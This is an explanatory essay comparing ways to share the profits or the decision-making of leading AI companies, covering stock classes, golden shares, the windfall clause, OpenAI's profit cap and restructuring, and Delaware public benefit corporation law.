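# Sharing control versus sharing the proceeds of advanced AI

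## Rights to money and rights to decide

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and the people who control those companies decide what to build, when to release it and on what terms. Politicians, researchers and the companies themselves have proposed two ways to make this acceptable to everyone else. One is to share the money, through pledges of future profit, dividends to households or stock for a public fund. The other is to share the decisions, through board seats, vetoes, independent trustees or legal duties. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) identify spreading profits and spreading governance as two of four meanings of "democratizing" AI, along with wider use and wider development, and warn that the four sometimes conflict.

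Proposals to share the money gained ground in 2026. In June, senior US officials began exploring whether the government could take stakes in leading AI companies and share the proceeds with the public (Chen, 2026, *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households*). The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders called for the public to own half of the AI companies (Hale, 2026, *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*). In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea of a smaller stake, with leading AI companies giving 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times story summarized in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026).

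If a plan of this sort works and an AI company pays everyone a yearly dividend, does anyone outside the company still have a complaint about who makes its decisions? The question arises because a claim on a company's money is separate from a say in its decisions, and company law lets different people hold them.

### One stake, two sets of rights

A share of stock combines cash-flow rights and control rights. Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to dividends when the company pays them and to part of the proceeds if someone buys the company. Control rights let the holder make or block decisions, for example by voting, appointing directors or vetoing a sale. In the simplest company, a person with a tenth of the shares gets a tenth of any payout to shareholders and a tenth of the votes.

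In Delaware, the US state whose law governs OpenAI and Anthropic, each share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise, under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* rules. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document a company files with the state. The Code's *Stock and Dividends* rules allow the charter to create several classes of stock, each with its own voting and money rights. A class may have full votes, limited votes or none, and it may have special rights that no other class has.

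Companies use this freedom mostly to raise money from outsiders while founders keep control. When SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, listed in June 2026, the public could buy shares with one vote each, while Musk and a few insiders held shares with ten. Musk has about 42 percent of the cash-flow rights and more than 80 percent of the votes, according to Adams and Ferreira (2026) in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*. They find that about 35 percent of US listings in 2025 had unequal votes, up from about 10 percent in 2000. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, sold non-voting shares to the public, as Solomon recounts in *Importance of Inferior Voting Rights*. At the dating company Bumble, most holders get one vote per share, while the founder and the investment firm Blackstone get ten. A stockholder sued over this, and the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld the arrangement in *Colon v. Bumble Inc*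 (2023). Laster, the judge, also described structures in which two classes of shares have equal votes but unequal rights to money.

Finance scholars disagree about whether separating votes from cash-flow rights hurts people who hold only rights to the money. *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) describes how a controlling group can keep full control of a company with less than half of the cash-flow rights, and analyzes the costs. Adams and Ferreira find the evidence on company value inconclusive, and they note that separation reduces the number of shares that must change hands for control to move. If a company has 100 shares with one vote each, a buyer needs 51 of them. If ten of the shares carry ten votes each and the other 90 carry one, the buyer needs only those ten, which hold 100 of the 190 votes. That may help a better manager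 take over, but it also means that outsiders who trust the present controller could find someone else in charge after a fairly small trade.

### A company with 100 shares

Suppose an AI company has 100 identical shares, of which the founder holds 60 and investors hold 40. If the company pays out $100 million this year, the founder receives $60 million, or $1 million per share. The founder also chooses the whole board, because under the default rule the candidates with the most votes win and the founder has 60 of the 100 votes. If the investors agreed to give something up for the public's benefit, they could do it in at least three ways, all of which Delaware law allows.

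In the first case, they hand ten shares to a public fund, and the company converts those shares into a class without votes. The fund receives $10 million but has no say, and the founder's share of the votes rises from three-fifths to two-thirds, because only 90 votes remain. Votes on the ten shares would have changed little, because the founder would still have had a majority. The $10 million is not guaranteed. A board decides whether to pay a dividend, and if it spends the whole $100 million on computer chips, the fund gets nothing that year, though its shares may be worth more later.

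The second way gives a government a single share that carries no dividend, so the other 99 shares split the $100 million. The charter forbids certain acts without the consent of whoever holds that share, such as selling the company, moving its headquarters abroad or releasing a model that has failed a safety test. The government can block these acts, but it cannot block anything else or make the company do anything. This is a golden share, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Misalignment Under the Radar* lists among nine possible ways for a holder to gain control beyond its ownership without an ordinary two-class structure.

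In the third, one share without a dividend goes to a group of trustees, and the charter gives its holder the right to elect three of the five directors. The founder's 60 votes now elect only the other two, so the trustees choose most of the board while earning nothing from the company. Other shareholders can't easily remove the trustees' directors, because under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* rules only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause. The charter could also give the trustees control with one seat, because Delaware allows some directors more votes than others. A single director with five votes would outvote four colleagues with one vote each.

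### What a board does

A company's board of directors is legally responsible for managing it. The board sets and oversees long-term plans and hires and fires the chief executive, though some major transactions also need the stockholders' approval. Stockholders normally elect directors every year, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove them. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, describes the two duties that directors owe to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation's interests rather than their own, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. Courts defer heavily to directors who meet those standards, even when the decision turns out badly. Directors therefore owe duties to the public fund with ten non-voting shares, but not to someone who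 loses a job to the company's product and owns no stock. Public benefit corporations are a partial exception, because their directors must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

### Legitimacy, legality and popularity

Legitimacy means that the people subject to power see those who hold it as entitled to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two uses of the word. In the descriptive use, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, power is legitimate when people believe that it is. In the normative use, it is legitimate when it meets some standard of justification, whatever people think.

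Beetham (1991) took a position between these in *The Legitimation of Power*. He argued that power is legitimate to the extent that it passes three tests: its holders acquired it and use it according to established rules, those rules can be justified by beliefs that the powerful and the subordinate share, and the subordinate have shown their consent through a recognized act, such as voting or entering a contract. An investigator can look for public evidence of all three without asking anyone whether they "believe in" the legitimacy of the arrangement.

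Every version of the 100-share company is lawful, including the original one in which the public got nothing. But legality satisfies only the first test. It doesn't settle whether the rules can be justified to people who had no part in making them.

Popularity is different from legitimacy. In a July 2026 survey, 69 percent of Americans supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). The survey is good evidence of what people want, but it does not settle whether the companies hold their present power rightfully, or whether the fund's managers would hold theirs rightfully. An unpopular elected government still has the right to govern until the next election. Legitimacy can also decline while opinions stay the same. Beetham argues that the British voting system was losing legitimacy because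 its results had diverged from the votes cast, even though people's belief in fair representation had not changed.

The idea applies to companies as well as states. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, points to social media, which gave people far more ways to publish but still provoked a long dispute over why a few firms should set the rules of online speech. A service can work well without settling who authorized its owner to govern. Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is exercised rightfully and credits Beetham for the definition, though Beetham's book argues against treating legitimacy as belief. Under Abiri's definition, a company could make its power legitimate with a good enough publicity campaign, which Beetham's account rules out.

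### Four questions for every arrangement

The legal holder of a right to money may differ from the people who benefit from it. A public fund, for example, can pay households directly or spend its income on schools. Rights to money also differ in when they pay out. Dividends are paid when a board declares them, sale proceeds come when somebody sells, and a share of profits above some very high threshold may never be paid.

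*Who can decide or block?* The trustees in the example can choose the people who set the company's direction, while the government, with its golden share, can only veto decisions. Many outsiders can do neither. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. That lets them see a great deal, but *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that at most AI laboratories outsiders can still only ask, warn or publish. The paper reserves the word "control" for people who can detect a problem, challenge a decision and prevent or interrupt it in time to make a difference.

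The holder of a right in a charter can go to court to enforce it, but there may be nobody who can enforce a promise in a blog post. For instance, if a Delaware company's annual election is 30 days overdue, any stockholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery to order one. Even a firm legal right is uncertain until somebody uses it, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to show a power to stop that someone has exercised or tested under independent observation, or to admit that none exists.

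Amending a company's charter can cancel these rights. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* rules, the board must propose an amendment and the holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it. In the original 100-share company, the founder could do this alone, with 60 votes and a board of the founder's choosing. A class of stock gets its own vote on any change that would harm its special rights, so the government with the single veto share would have to agree to lose its veto. The trustees are protected because stockholders can vote only on amendments the board proposes, and the trustees' three directors can decline to propose one. The public fund is the most exposed. Its class can vote down an amendment that takes away its right to dividends, but if the company sells 100 new shares to somebody else, the fund's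 ten shares fall from a tenth of the company to a twentieth.

A charter can also require a supermajority, a share of the vote well above one half. If a change needs 80 votes out of 100, the founder needs 20 from other people, and repealing the 80-vote rule also takes 80 votes. Terms can also be set outside the charter, in a statute that a legislature can repeal or a voluntary pledge that the company can often drop at any time.

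The eight arrangements below differ most visibly in what they offer to people other than a company's founders, managers and ordinary investors.

| Arrangement | Money shared | Decisions shared |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause and OpenAI's profit cap | Profits above a high threshold | None |
| Public benefit corporation | None required | No votes; directors must weigh other people's interests |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake | Power to appoint the board |
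| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Votes for directors |
| Golden shares and passive state holdings | Little or none from a golden share; returns from a passive holding | Veto over listed acts from a golden share; little or no say from a passive holding |
| Public wealth fund with donated shares | Returns on the donated stock | Depends on whether the shares carry votes |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (proposed) | Half the shares | Half the votes |
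| Worker directors and citizens' panels | None | Board seats for employees; advice or decisions from panels |

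## Pledges to share profits: the windfall clause and OpenAI's profit cap

Under a windfall clause, an AI company commits in advance to give away a set share of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. The commitment costs the company little, because its profits may never reach that level. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed the proposal in *The Windfall Clause* at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. It addresses a future they considered unlikely but possible, in which one or a few firms capture much of the wealth from advanced AI while large numbers of people lose their work.

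### The trigger and the rates

The clause compares a company's annual pre-tax profit with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A threshold in dollars would go out of date as the economy grew, and AI might make it grow very fast. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a windfall begins at about 1 percent of world output. A shorter conference paper, also called *The Windfall Clause* (2019), defines windfall profits as those a firm could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI.

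Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, as with income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues offer this schedule as an illustration and expect a real one to differ.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Portion of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the 1 percent rate starts at $120 billion of profit, the 20 percent rate at $1.2 trillion and the 50 percent rate at $12 trillion. An AI company that made a profit of $3 trillion in a year, or 2.5 percent of world output, would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1 percent on the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion) and 20 percent on the remaining $1.8 trillion ($360 billion). The total would be $370.8 billion, or about 12 percent of the profit. If the same company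 made $500 billion, it would owe $3.8 billion, or less than 1 percent.

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one company, the state oil producer Saudi Aramco, that earned enough to owe anything. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1 percent bracket, which roughly matches what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity, partly because a company that has paid small sums for years will find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be legally bound. The bracket also lets recipients practice spending the money while the amounts are still small.

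The schedule applies to each company separately. Five rival AI companies that each made profits equal to 0.9 percent of world output would make $5.4 trillion between them and owe about $48 billion. A single company with the same $5.4 trillion would owe about $851 billion. The clause would therefore raise far more from a monopoly than from competitors with the same total profits. O'Keefe and colleagues say that they designed it for a narrow set of futures and that other policies would have to deal with the rest.

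"The Windfall Clause" also discusses other legal forms. A company could owe a share of its market value instead of its profit. It could also owe stock, issuing new shares to a nonprofit once profits or market value passed a threshold, perhaps through bonds that convert into shares only at that point. Existing shareholders would then own a smaller part of the company, and the nonprofit would receive part of all later payouts. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend that such shares carry no votes, so the nonprofit would have cash-flow rights without control rights. Another form caps what each shareholder can earn and gives away the rest, as OpenAI had done the year before.

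### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues expect that signing a windfall clause would bring a company goodwill from customers, help it hire and lower its political risk. On hiring, they cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent less in wages than firms with a poor one. These benefits would begin when the company signed, while the costs would come decades later, if at all.

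To show how low the cost could be, *The Windfall Clause* uses the example of a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. Under the paper's payment schedule and forecast of world output, the company would then owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10 percent a year and multiplied by the 1 percent chance, those payments would cost about $650 million in 2019. By comparison, the drug maker Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million in cash that year.

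That figure depends almost entirely on how remote the windfall looks. With a 20 percent chance and a start ten years away, the same calculation gives about $340 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive because a firm becomes less likely to sign once it sees a clear prospect of windfall profits. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026). The directors of a company worth that much could not easily put the chance of a windfall at 1 percent, so it may be too late to sign cheaply.

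The legal case for the clause rests on the same arithmetic. Directors owe their loyalty to the corporation, so Delaware courts ask whether a charitable gift is reasonable. As a guide, they use the federal limit on tax deductions, which is 10 percent of yearly taxable income. Donations by the company with $3 trillion of profit would exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signed it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options were probably reasonable when the company granted them, though they look wildly excessive in hindsight. The argument is good for a young company but gets weaker as the windfall gets closer.

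*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) offers a different answer to the worry that nobody would sign, using a mathematical model of a race to build transformative AI. In such a race, a firm can move faster by skimping on safety, and a clause that reduces the winner's prize also reduces the reward for skimping. The paper finds that if firms agree to a clause before anyone has a clear lead, it can often raise every firm's expected payoff and, in theory, guarantee full safety. The result applies when all the firms sign early, and it is of little use for predicting what happens if one firm signs alone.

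One argument for the windfall clause, that it lowers a company's political risk, should worry anyone who wants a say in the company's decisions. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that governments may be less inclined to tax or seize a company that has promised to share a windfall, and that people who expect to benefit may press their governments not to interfere. They note that citizens would have to weigh the benefits of regulating a monopoly against the smaller windfall that would result. A clause that worked this way would give the public money and also a reason to leave the company's managers alone.

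### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI helped fund the Oxford research, and by then it had made its own promise to share profits. It began as a nonprofit, and in March 2019 it set up a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced that returns to investors and employees would be capped and that anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion.

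OpenAI negotiated the caps investor by investor and expected later caps to be lower. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the round with returns capped at 100 times the investment. OpenAI never published the full terms, so outsiders could not work out how much the company had to pay its investors before the nonprofit received anything.

The cap was both stricter and looser than a windfall clause. Above the threshold, the nonprofit would have received all further returns rather than 20 or 50 percent. But the threshold depended on how much each investor had received, not on the company's profits, and 100 times the investment is a very high ceiling. At the 2025 restructuring's valuation of about $500 billion, even an investor whose stake had never been diluted would have had a hundredfold gain only by buying in when the company was worth $5 billion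 or less.

*Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that collects press coverage from 2023, cites reports that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. If the increases compounded, a cap of 100 times the investment would become about 620 times after ten years and more than 3,800 times after twenty. An investment would have to grow faster than 20 percent a year to get closer to the cap. OpenAI had left room for such changes in 2019, when it wrote that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

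OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, did not mention the caps, and in May 2025 the company made clear that it would remove them. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* forecast that investors would receive ordinary stock with uncapped profits, and that in return those who could have demanded $26.6 billion back would approve the plan. The caps ended when the restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025.

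The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its right to all profits above the caps. In exchange it received a 26 percent stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant. The warrant gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee. Press reports had put the nonprofit's earlier ordinary stake at about 2 percent.

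OpenAI has disclosed neither the caps nor the number of shares in the warrant, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was a fair price. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps totaled $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion over its life, the old right would have brought the nonprofit nothing, while a 26 percent stake would bring $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the old right would have brought $9 trillion, and the stake would bring $2.6 trillion plus whatever the warrant added. The nonprofit gave up most of an enormous but improbable fortune for a large sum it could begin to spend. Not For Private Gain (2026) concedes the benefit of having that sum, and puts the stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026. What the nonprofit gave up matters more for the public, since the cap was meant for a future in which OpenAI becomes immensely rich.

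### Promises in force in December 2026

No AI developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's warrant comes closest, because it gives the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation extra stock when the company's value passes a threshold, much as O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed. But the Foundation also has to approve OpenAI's safety decisions, and it earns more if the share price rises tenfold by a deadline. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the Foundation to favor speed when caution would serve the public better, a side effect that O'Keefe and colleagues did not discuss. Anthropic's board may add stock to the company's public benefit fund each time the company's value rises by half, but it is not required to.

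Founders have made larger promises with weaker terms, and one who backed out would lose only some reputation. Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their personal stakes, worth $112 billion at the price of the November share sale. Canelakes reports that Anthropic, in its filing for that sale, calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Elon Musk has pledged SpaceX shares to children across America, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price Promise* (2026).

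### Who chooses the recipients

The company in the worked example would hand over $370.8 billion in one year. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in the whole of 2025, so whoever distributed the money would have more than half as much to spend as every American donor combined. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that because the clause should benefit everyone, everyone should have some voice in how the money is spent, and they sketch three ways to organize it:

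- A fund run by experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would look for the projects that do the most good per dollar. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and none could approve grants that mainly benefit their own country.
- A trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. Beneficiaries could hold the trustees to account in court.
- A group of teams that use AI to advance the United Nations' development goals, under an oversight body whose seats could be divided among governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives.

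Most of these ideas take the choice of recipients away from the company, although O'Keefe and colleagues would give firms some influence to win their agreement. Actual company plans are much vaguer. In October 2026, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) found in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* that the companies had not yet decided who would choose the recipients. Under OpenAI's cap, the nonprofit's directors would have chosen them, and under a founder's pledge, the founder chooses.

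### Who can sue

A windfall clause would be a contract between an AI company and a distributor, an organization that receives the money and passes it on. If the company failed to pay, the distributor could sue. American courts often enforce promises to charities even when the charity gave nothing in return, though California and New York require someone to have acted in reliance on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up the distributor would count as reliance.

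Ordinary people would have much less power. At most charities, only a state attorney general can sue managers who misuse funds, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that a distributor's charter could give an outside party the right to monitor the managers and sue them.

A shareholder who objected to the payments might also sue to stop them, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect such a suit to fail. Shareholders normally have three years from signing to sue, so a suit filed only once the windfall arrived would probably come too late, and Delaware courts rarely cancel the contract rights of an innocent third party.

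Even if a court rules against the company, it might award damages instead of ordering the company to pay in full, according to *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a critique by a law student. The critique suggests that the contract name an order to perform the promise as the main remedy. It also favors promising a special class of shares, because courts are more willing to order the delivery of something the other side could not buy elsewhere. *England & Wales & Windfalls* compares English and Delaware law and finds several differences that could make a clause hard to enforce in the United Kingdom.

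The end of OpenAI's cap exposed a weakness that none of these remedies addresses. The nonprofit that held the right agreed to exchange it for something else, so no one had to break a contract. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected but chose not to after obtaining 20 concessions. The public, which was supposed to benefit, had no vote on the exchange and could not see its terms. A promise of money lasts only as long as the recipient is willing to hold the company to it, so the choice of recipient matters as much as the schedule of rates.

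### Can accounting avoid the trigger?

O'Keefe and colleagues address the obvious ways a company might avoid paying. If it moved profits into a subsidiary, the contract could count the profits of all its affiliates together. If it first paid everything out as dividends, it would break the law, because a company may pay dividends only from what remains after its debts, and a binding clause would be a debt. If it sold its AI business to a firm that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit, and the company would owe a share of it under the clause. They accept that other ways to avoid paying probably remain.

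Reinvestment looks harder to deal with. A company that spends nearly all its income on computing and salaries can dominate its industry for years while reporting modest profits and owing very little. O'Keefe and colleagues want firms to be able to reinvest prudently without penalty, but leave the accounting rules for later work. A trigger based on market value would be harder to avoid, because managers who pushed the share price down would anger shareholders. But a company could owe money in a year when it made no profit.

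Critics might also say that investors will prefer companies that have not signed, since those companies keep all their profits. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that signatories pay in stock and stay free to issue new preferred shares that rank ahead of the public's shares. This would protect new investors from the clause, but it opens another gap, because the company would decide how many of these shares to issue.

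### Could anyone make a windfall company pay?

By definition, a company that owed money under the clause would be among the most powerful organizations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues write that it might defeat every lawsuit, find unanticipated loopholes, or bribe and threaten lawmakers, judges and witnesses. They suggest choosing courts with broad jurisdiction and a record of stable enforcement, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor an ownership stake and access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. They believe the clause would slightly reduce the company's power but do not claim it solves the problem, which they see as a threat to the rule of law in general.

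The suggestions from O'Keefe and colleagues work best before the company becomes powerful. After that, the distributor would need the company's own AI just when the company had most reason to withhold it, and could get it only through a court order. An ownership stake helps more, because the distributor would not have to wait for a yearly payment, but O'Keefe and colleagues want that stake to carry no votes. The holder could sue if directors breached their duties but could not vote to replace them.

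O'Keefe and colleagues also answer the objection that their proposal leaves control of advanced AI in private hands. They sympathize with it, but say they deliberately focused on who should benefit from the technology because who should control it is a harder question. They think full sharing of control may be desirable, but they neither claim that it is nor examine the question closely. They do insist that the power to choose who receives the windfall should extend beyond the company.

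## The duties of a public benefit corporation

A windfall clause takes effect only after a company has made very large profits, and until then leaves every decision to its managers. Public benefit corporation (PBC) law changes what directors must consider from the day a company becomes a PBC, but it does not require the company to give up any of its profits. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware PBCs, while Google's parent, Alphabet, is a traditional for-profit corporation.

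### What the statute requires

Delaware added the public benefit corporation to its corporation law in August 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* rules require the company to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. This can be almost any benefit, including an artistic, religious or scientific one, to people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as stockholders. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and OpenAI's says that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity.

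Directors must then balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. At an AI company, the people affected could include users and workers whose jobs the product replaces. The statute assigns no weights to the three, and Delaware's courts have given no guidance on weighing them. Fried and Reiter (2026), two Harvard legal scholars, point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that directors could count all three equally, or give profit 20 percent and the others 40 percent each. Directors could also favor profit, and Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's directors could always choose to put investors first. On safety and security, however, OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission.

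At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement about its public benefit and the people the company affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards and an assessment of the results. The board therefore sets the goals and assesses the company's performance against them. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, though its charter can require both.

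### How a court would judge a decision

Suppose a PBC has a new AI model ready to sell, and its testers ask for three more months to study a dangerous capability. Waiting would cost $2 billion in sales. The directors read the testers' report, discuss it and vote to release the model. Under the statute, they have met their duty if they were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." If rivals are about to sell similar models, a sensible person could easily approve. If the directors had voted to wait, the same test would have protected them from stockholders who wanted the $2 billion.

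Owning company stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless the same holding would create one at an ordinary corporation. Directors whose wealth rises with the share price can therefore usually count as disinterested. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests has not acted in bad faith or breached the duty of loyalty. Delaware companies can use their charters to shield directors from paying damages for lesser failures, and OpenAI's charter does so. A stockholder could still sue for a court order requiring the board to change course, but has little financial reason to do so without damages to collect from the directors.

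### Who can sue

Only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty. Under the Delaware Code, a person's interest in the public benefit or in the effects of the company's conduct does not give directors a duty to that person. A person injured by an AI product may still sue the company under other laws, but cannot sue the directors for giving public safety too little weight.

The stockholders who sue must also together own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion in its 2025 restructuring, so 2 percent was worth about $10 billion. At Anthropic's November 2026 valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2 percent would be $30 billion, but because the company is now listed, $2 million is enough. An advocacy group could raise that much and buy the stock, but if it sued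 on the company's behalf, it could generally challenge only decisions made after it bought its shares.

Sharing the money can therefore give outsiders a way to enforce the duty. If the 100-share company were a PBC, the public fund's ten non-voting shares would entitle it to sue over the balancing duty, though the court would still apply the lenient test to the directors' decisions.

Charity law lets state attorneys general protect a nonprofit's charitable purpose on the public's behalf, but PBC law gives no official an equivalent role. When OpenAI first proposed to restructure, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* warned the attorneys general of California and Delaware that they would lose this power under the plan. The attorneys general kept some oversight of OpenAI only because they negotiated it as a condition of the restructuring.

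There is little evidence so far that becoming a public benefit corporation changes what a company does. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have different legal structures but describe their missions in similar words, and concludes that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favor of financial interests. Lévesque points to the cost of AI, which forces companies to keep raising money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The three companies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of legal form. But the duty was unlikely to determine whether directors release a model, since they can satisfy it either by releasing the model or by holding it back.

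### The case for the form

Defenders of the PBC value the freedom it gives directors. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), a law firm's introduction to the then-new statute, contrasts this freedom with directors' traditional duty to maximize value for stockholders. A PBC's board would face little legal risk if it announced that it was shelving a profitable model for a year purely for the public's sake, whereas an ordinary corporation's board would invite a lawsuit from investors.

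The PBC form matters more when the sacrifice of profit is larger. Fried and Reiter note that managers of ordinary companies can already get away with giving up profit for the public good if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional. The PBC form allows large, obvious and continuing sacrifices, which an AI company might have to make if one of its models proved dangerous. It also means that a chief executive who wants an early release can't tell the board that the law requires it. The form helps directors who already want to be careful, but it doesn't give other directors a reason to be.

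Being a public benefit corporation may make it harder for a company to raise money. In May 2025, Altman said that fundraising would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company" (Fortune, 2025). Even so, investors have since put enormous sums into OpenAI and Anthropic. Some may share the companies' missions, and others may expect that the missions will rarely cost them much.

### Joining and leaving

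Until 2020, a Delaware company needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock to become a PBC or to stop being one. Stockholders who opposed becoming a PBC also had a right of appraisal, so they could have a court set a fair price for their shares and make the company pay it in cash. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still included a section on these votes and appraisal rights. The 2020 amendments removed both the two-thirds vote and the appraisal right, so a company now follows the ordinary procedure for amending its charter.

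Before 2020, the founder of the 100-share company would have needed at least seven votes from other stockholders to turn it into a PBC or to turn it back. Now the founder can do either alone. The change made the form more attractive to companies that were unsure about it, because they could leave more easily. It also weakened the promise to the public, except at companies whose charters set a higher threshold.

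xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how little it can take to leave. SilverFlume (2023), Nevada's online business register, records that the company was formed there on March 9, 2023. It took on benefit corporation status under Nevada law, which made greater demands than Delaware's on reporting. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, xAI had to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and to publish a report on it. In May 2024, about 14 months after its formation, xAI dropped the status, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* later reported from state records and a CNBC story. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time. The change attracted so little notice that a year later Fortune still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form.

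xAI was a young private company closely tied to its founder, and a listed company would find it much harder to leave unnoticed, because it would have to put the change to a stockholder vote. But the public would have no vote in either case. OpenAI's status is more secure because its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, can veto changes to the company's public benefit. That protection comes from a control right in OpenAI's charter, and other PBCs do not get it automatically.

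### What Ben & Jerry's board could do

Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream company known for its progressive politics, tried a stronger arrangement long before the AI companies did. When it agreed in 2000 to sell itself to the consumer goods group Unilever, the sale contract created a board of 11 to guard the brand's social mission. Unilever filled two of the seats, one of them with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine. They elected their own successors, and nobody else could remove them.

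Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The Ben & Jerry's board had primary responsibility for the social mission, decided where the company's charitable donations went, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. The contract also let Ben & Jerry's seek a court order if Unilever broke the terms, which gave the mission defenders in court that PBC law does not provide.

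For about 20 years, the two sides settled their disputes privately. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, by arguing that the closure would conflict with the social mission. Then, in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew the license of the Israeli company that sold it there. The board had pressed for this over Unilever's objections. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever holdings. Unilever soon lost almost $10 billion in market value, though it had also published disappointing results around the same time.

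In June 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the right to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories. The board sued, and in the settlement Unilever agreed to buy Palestinian almonds and pay $5 million over two years for human rights and humanitarian groups. The board sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and public statements. An arbitrator had already found that one of Unilever's refusals to approve donations was reasonable.

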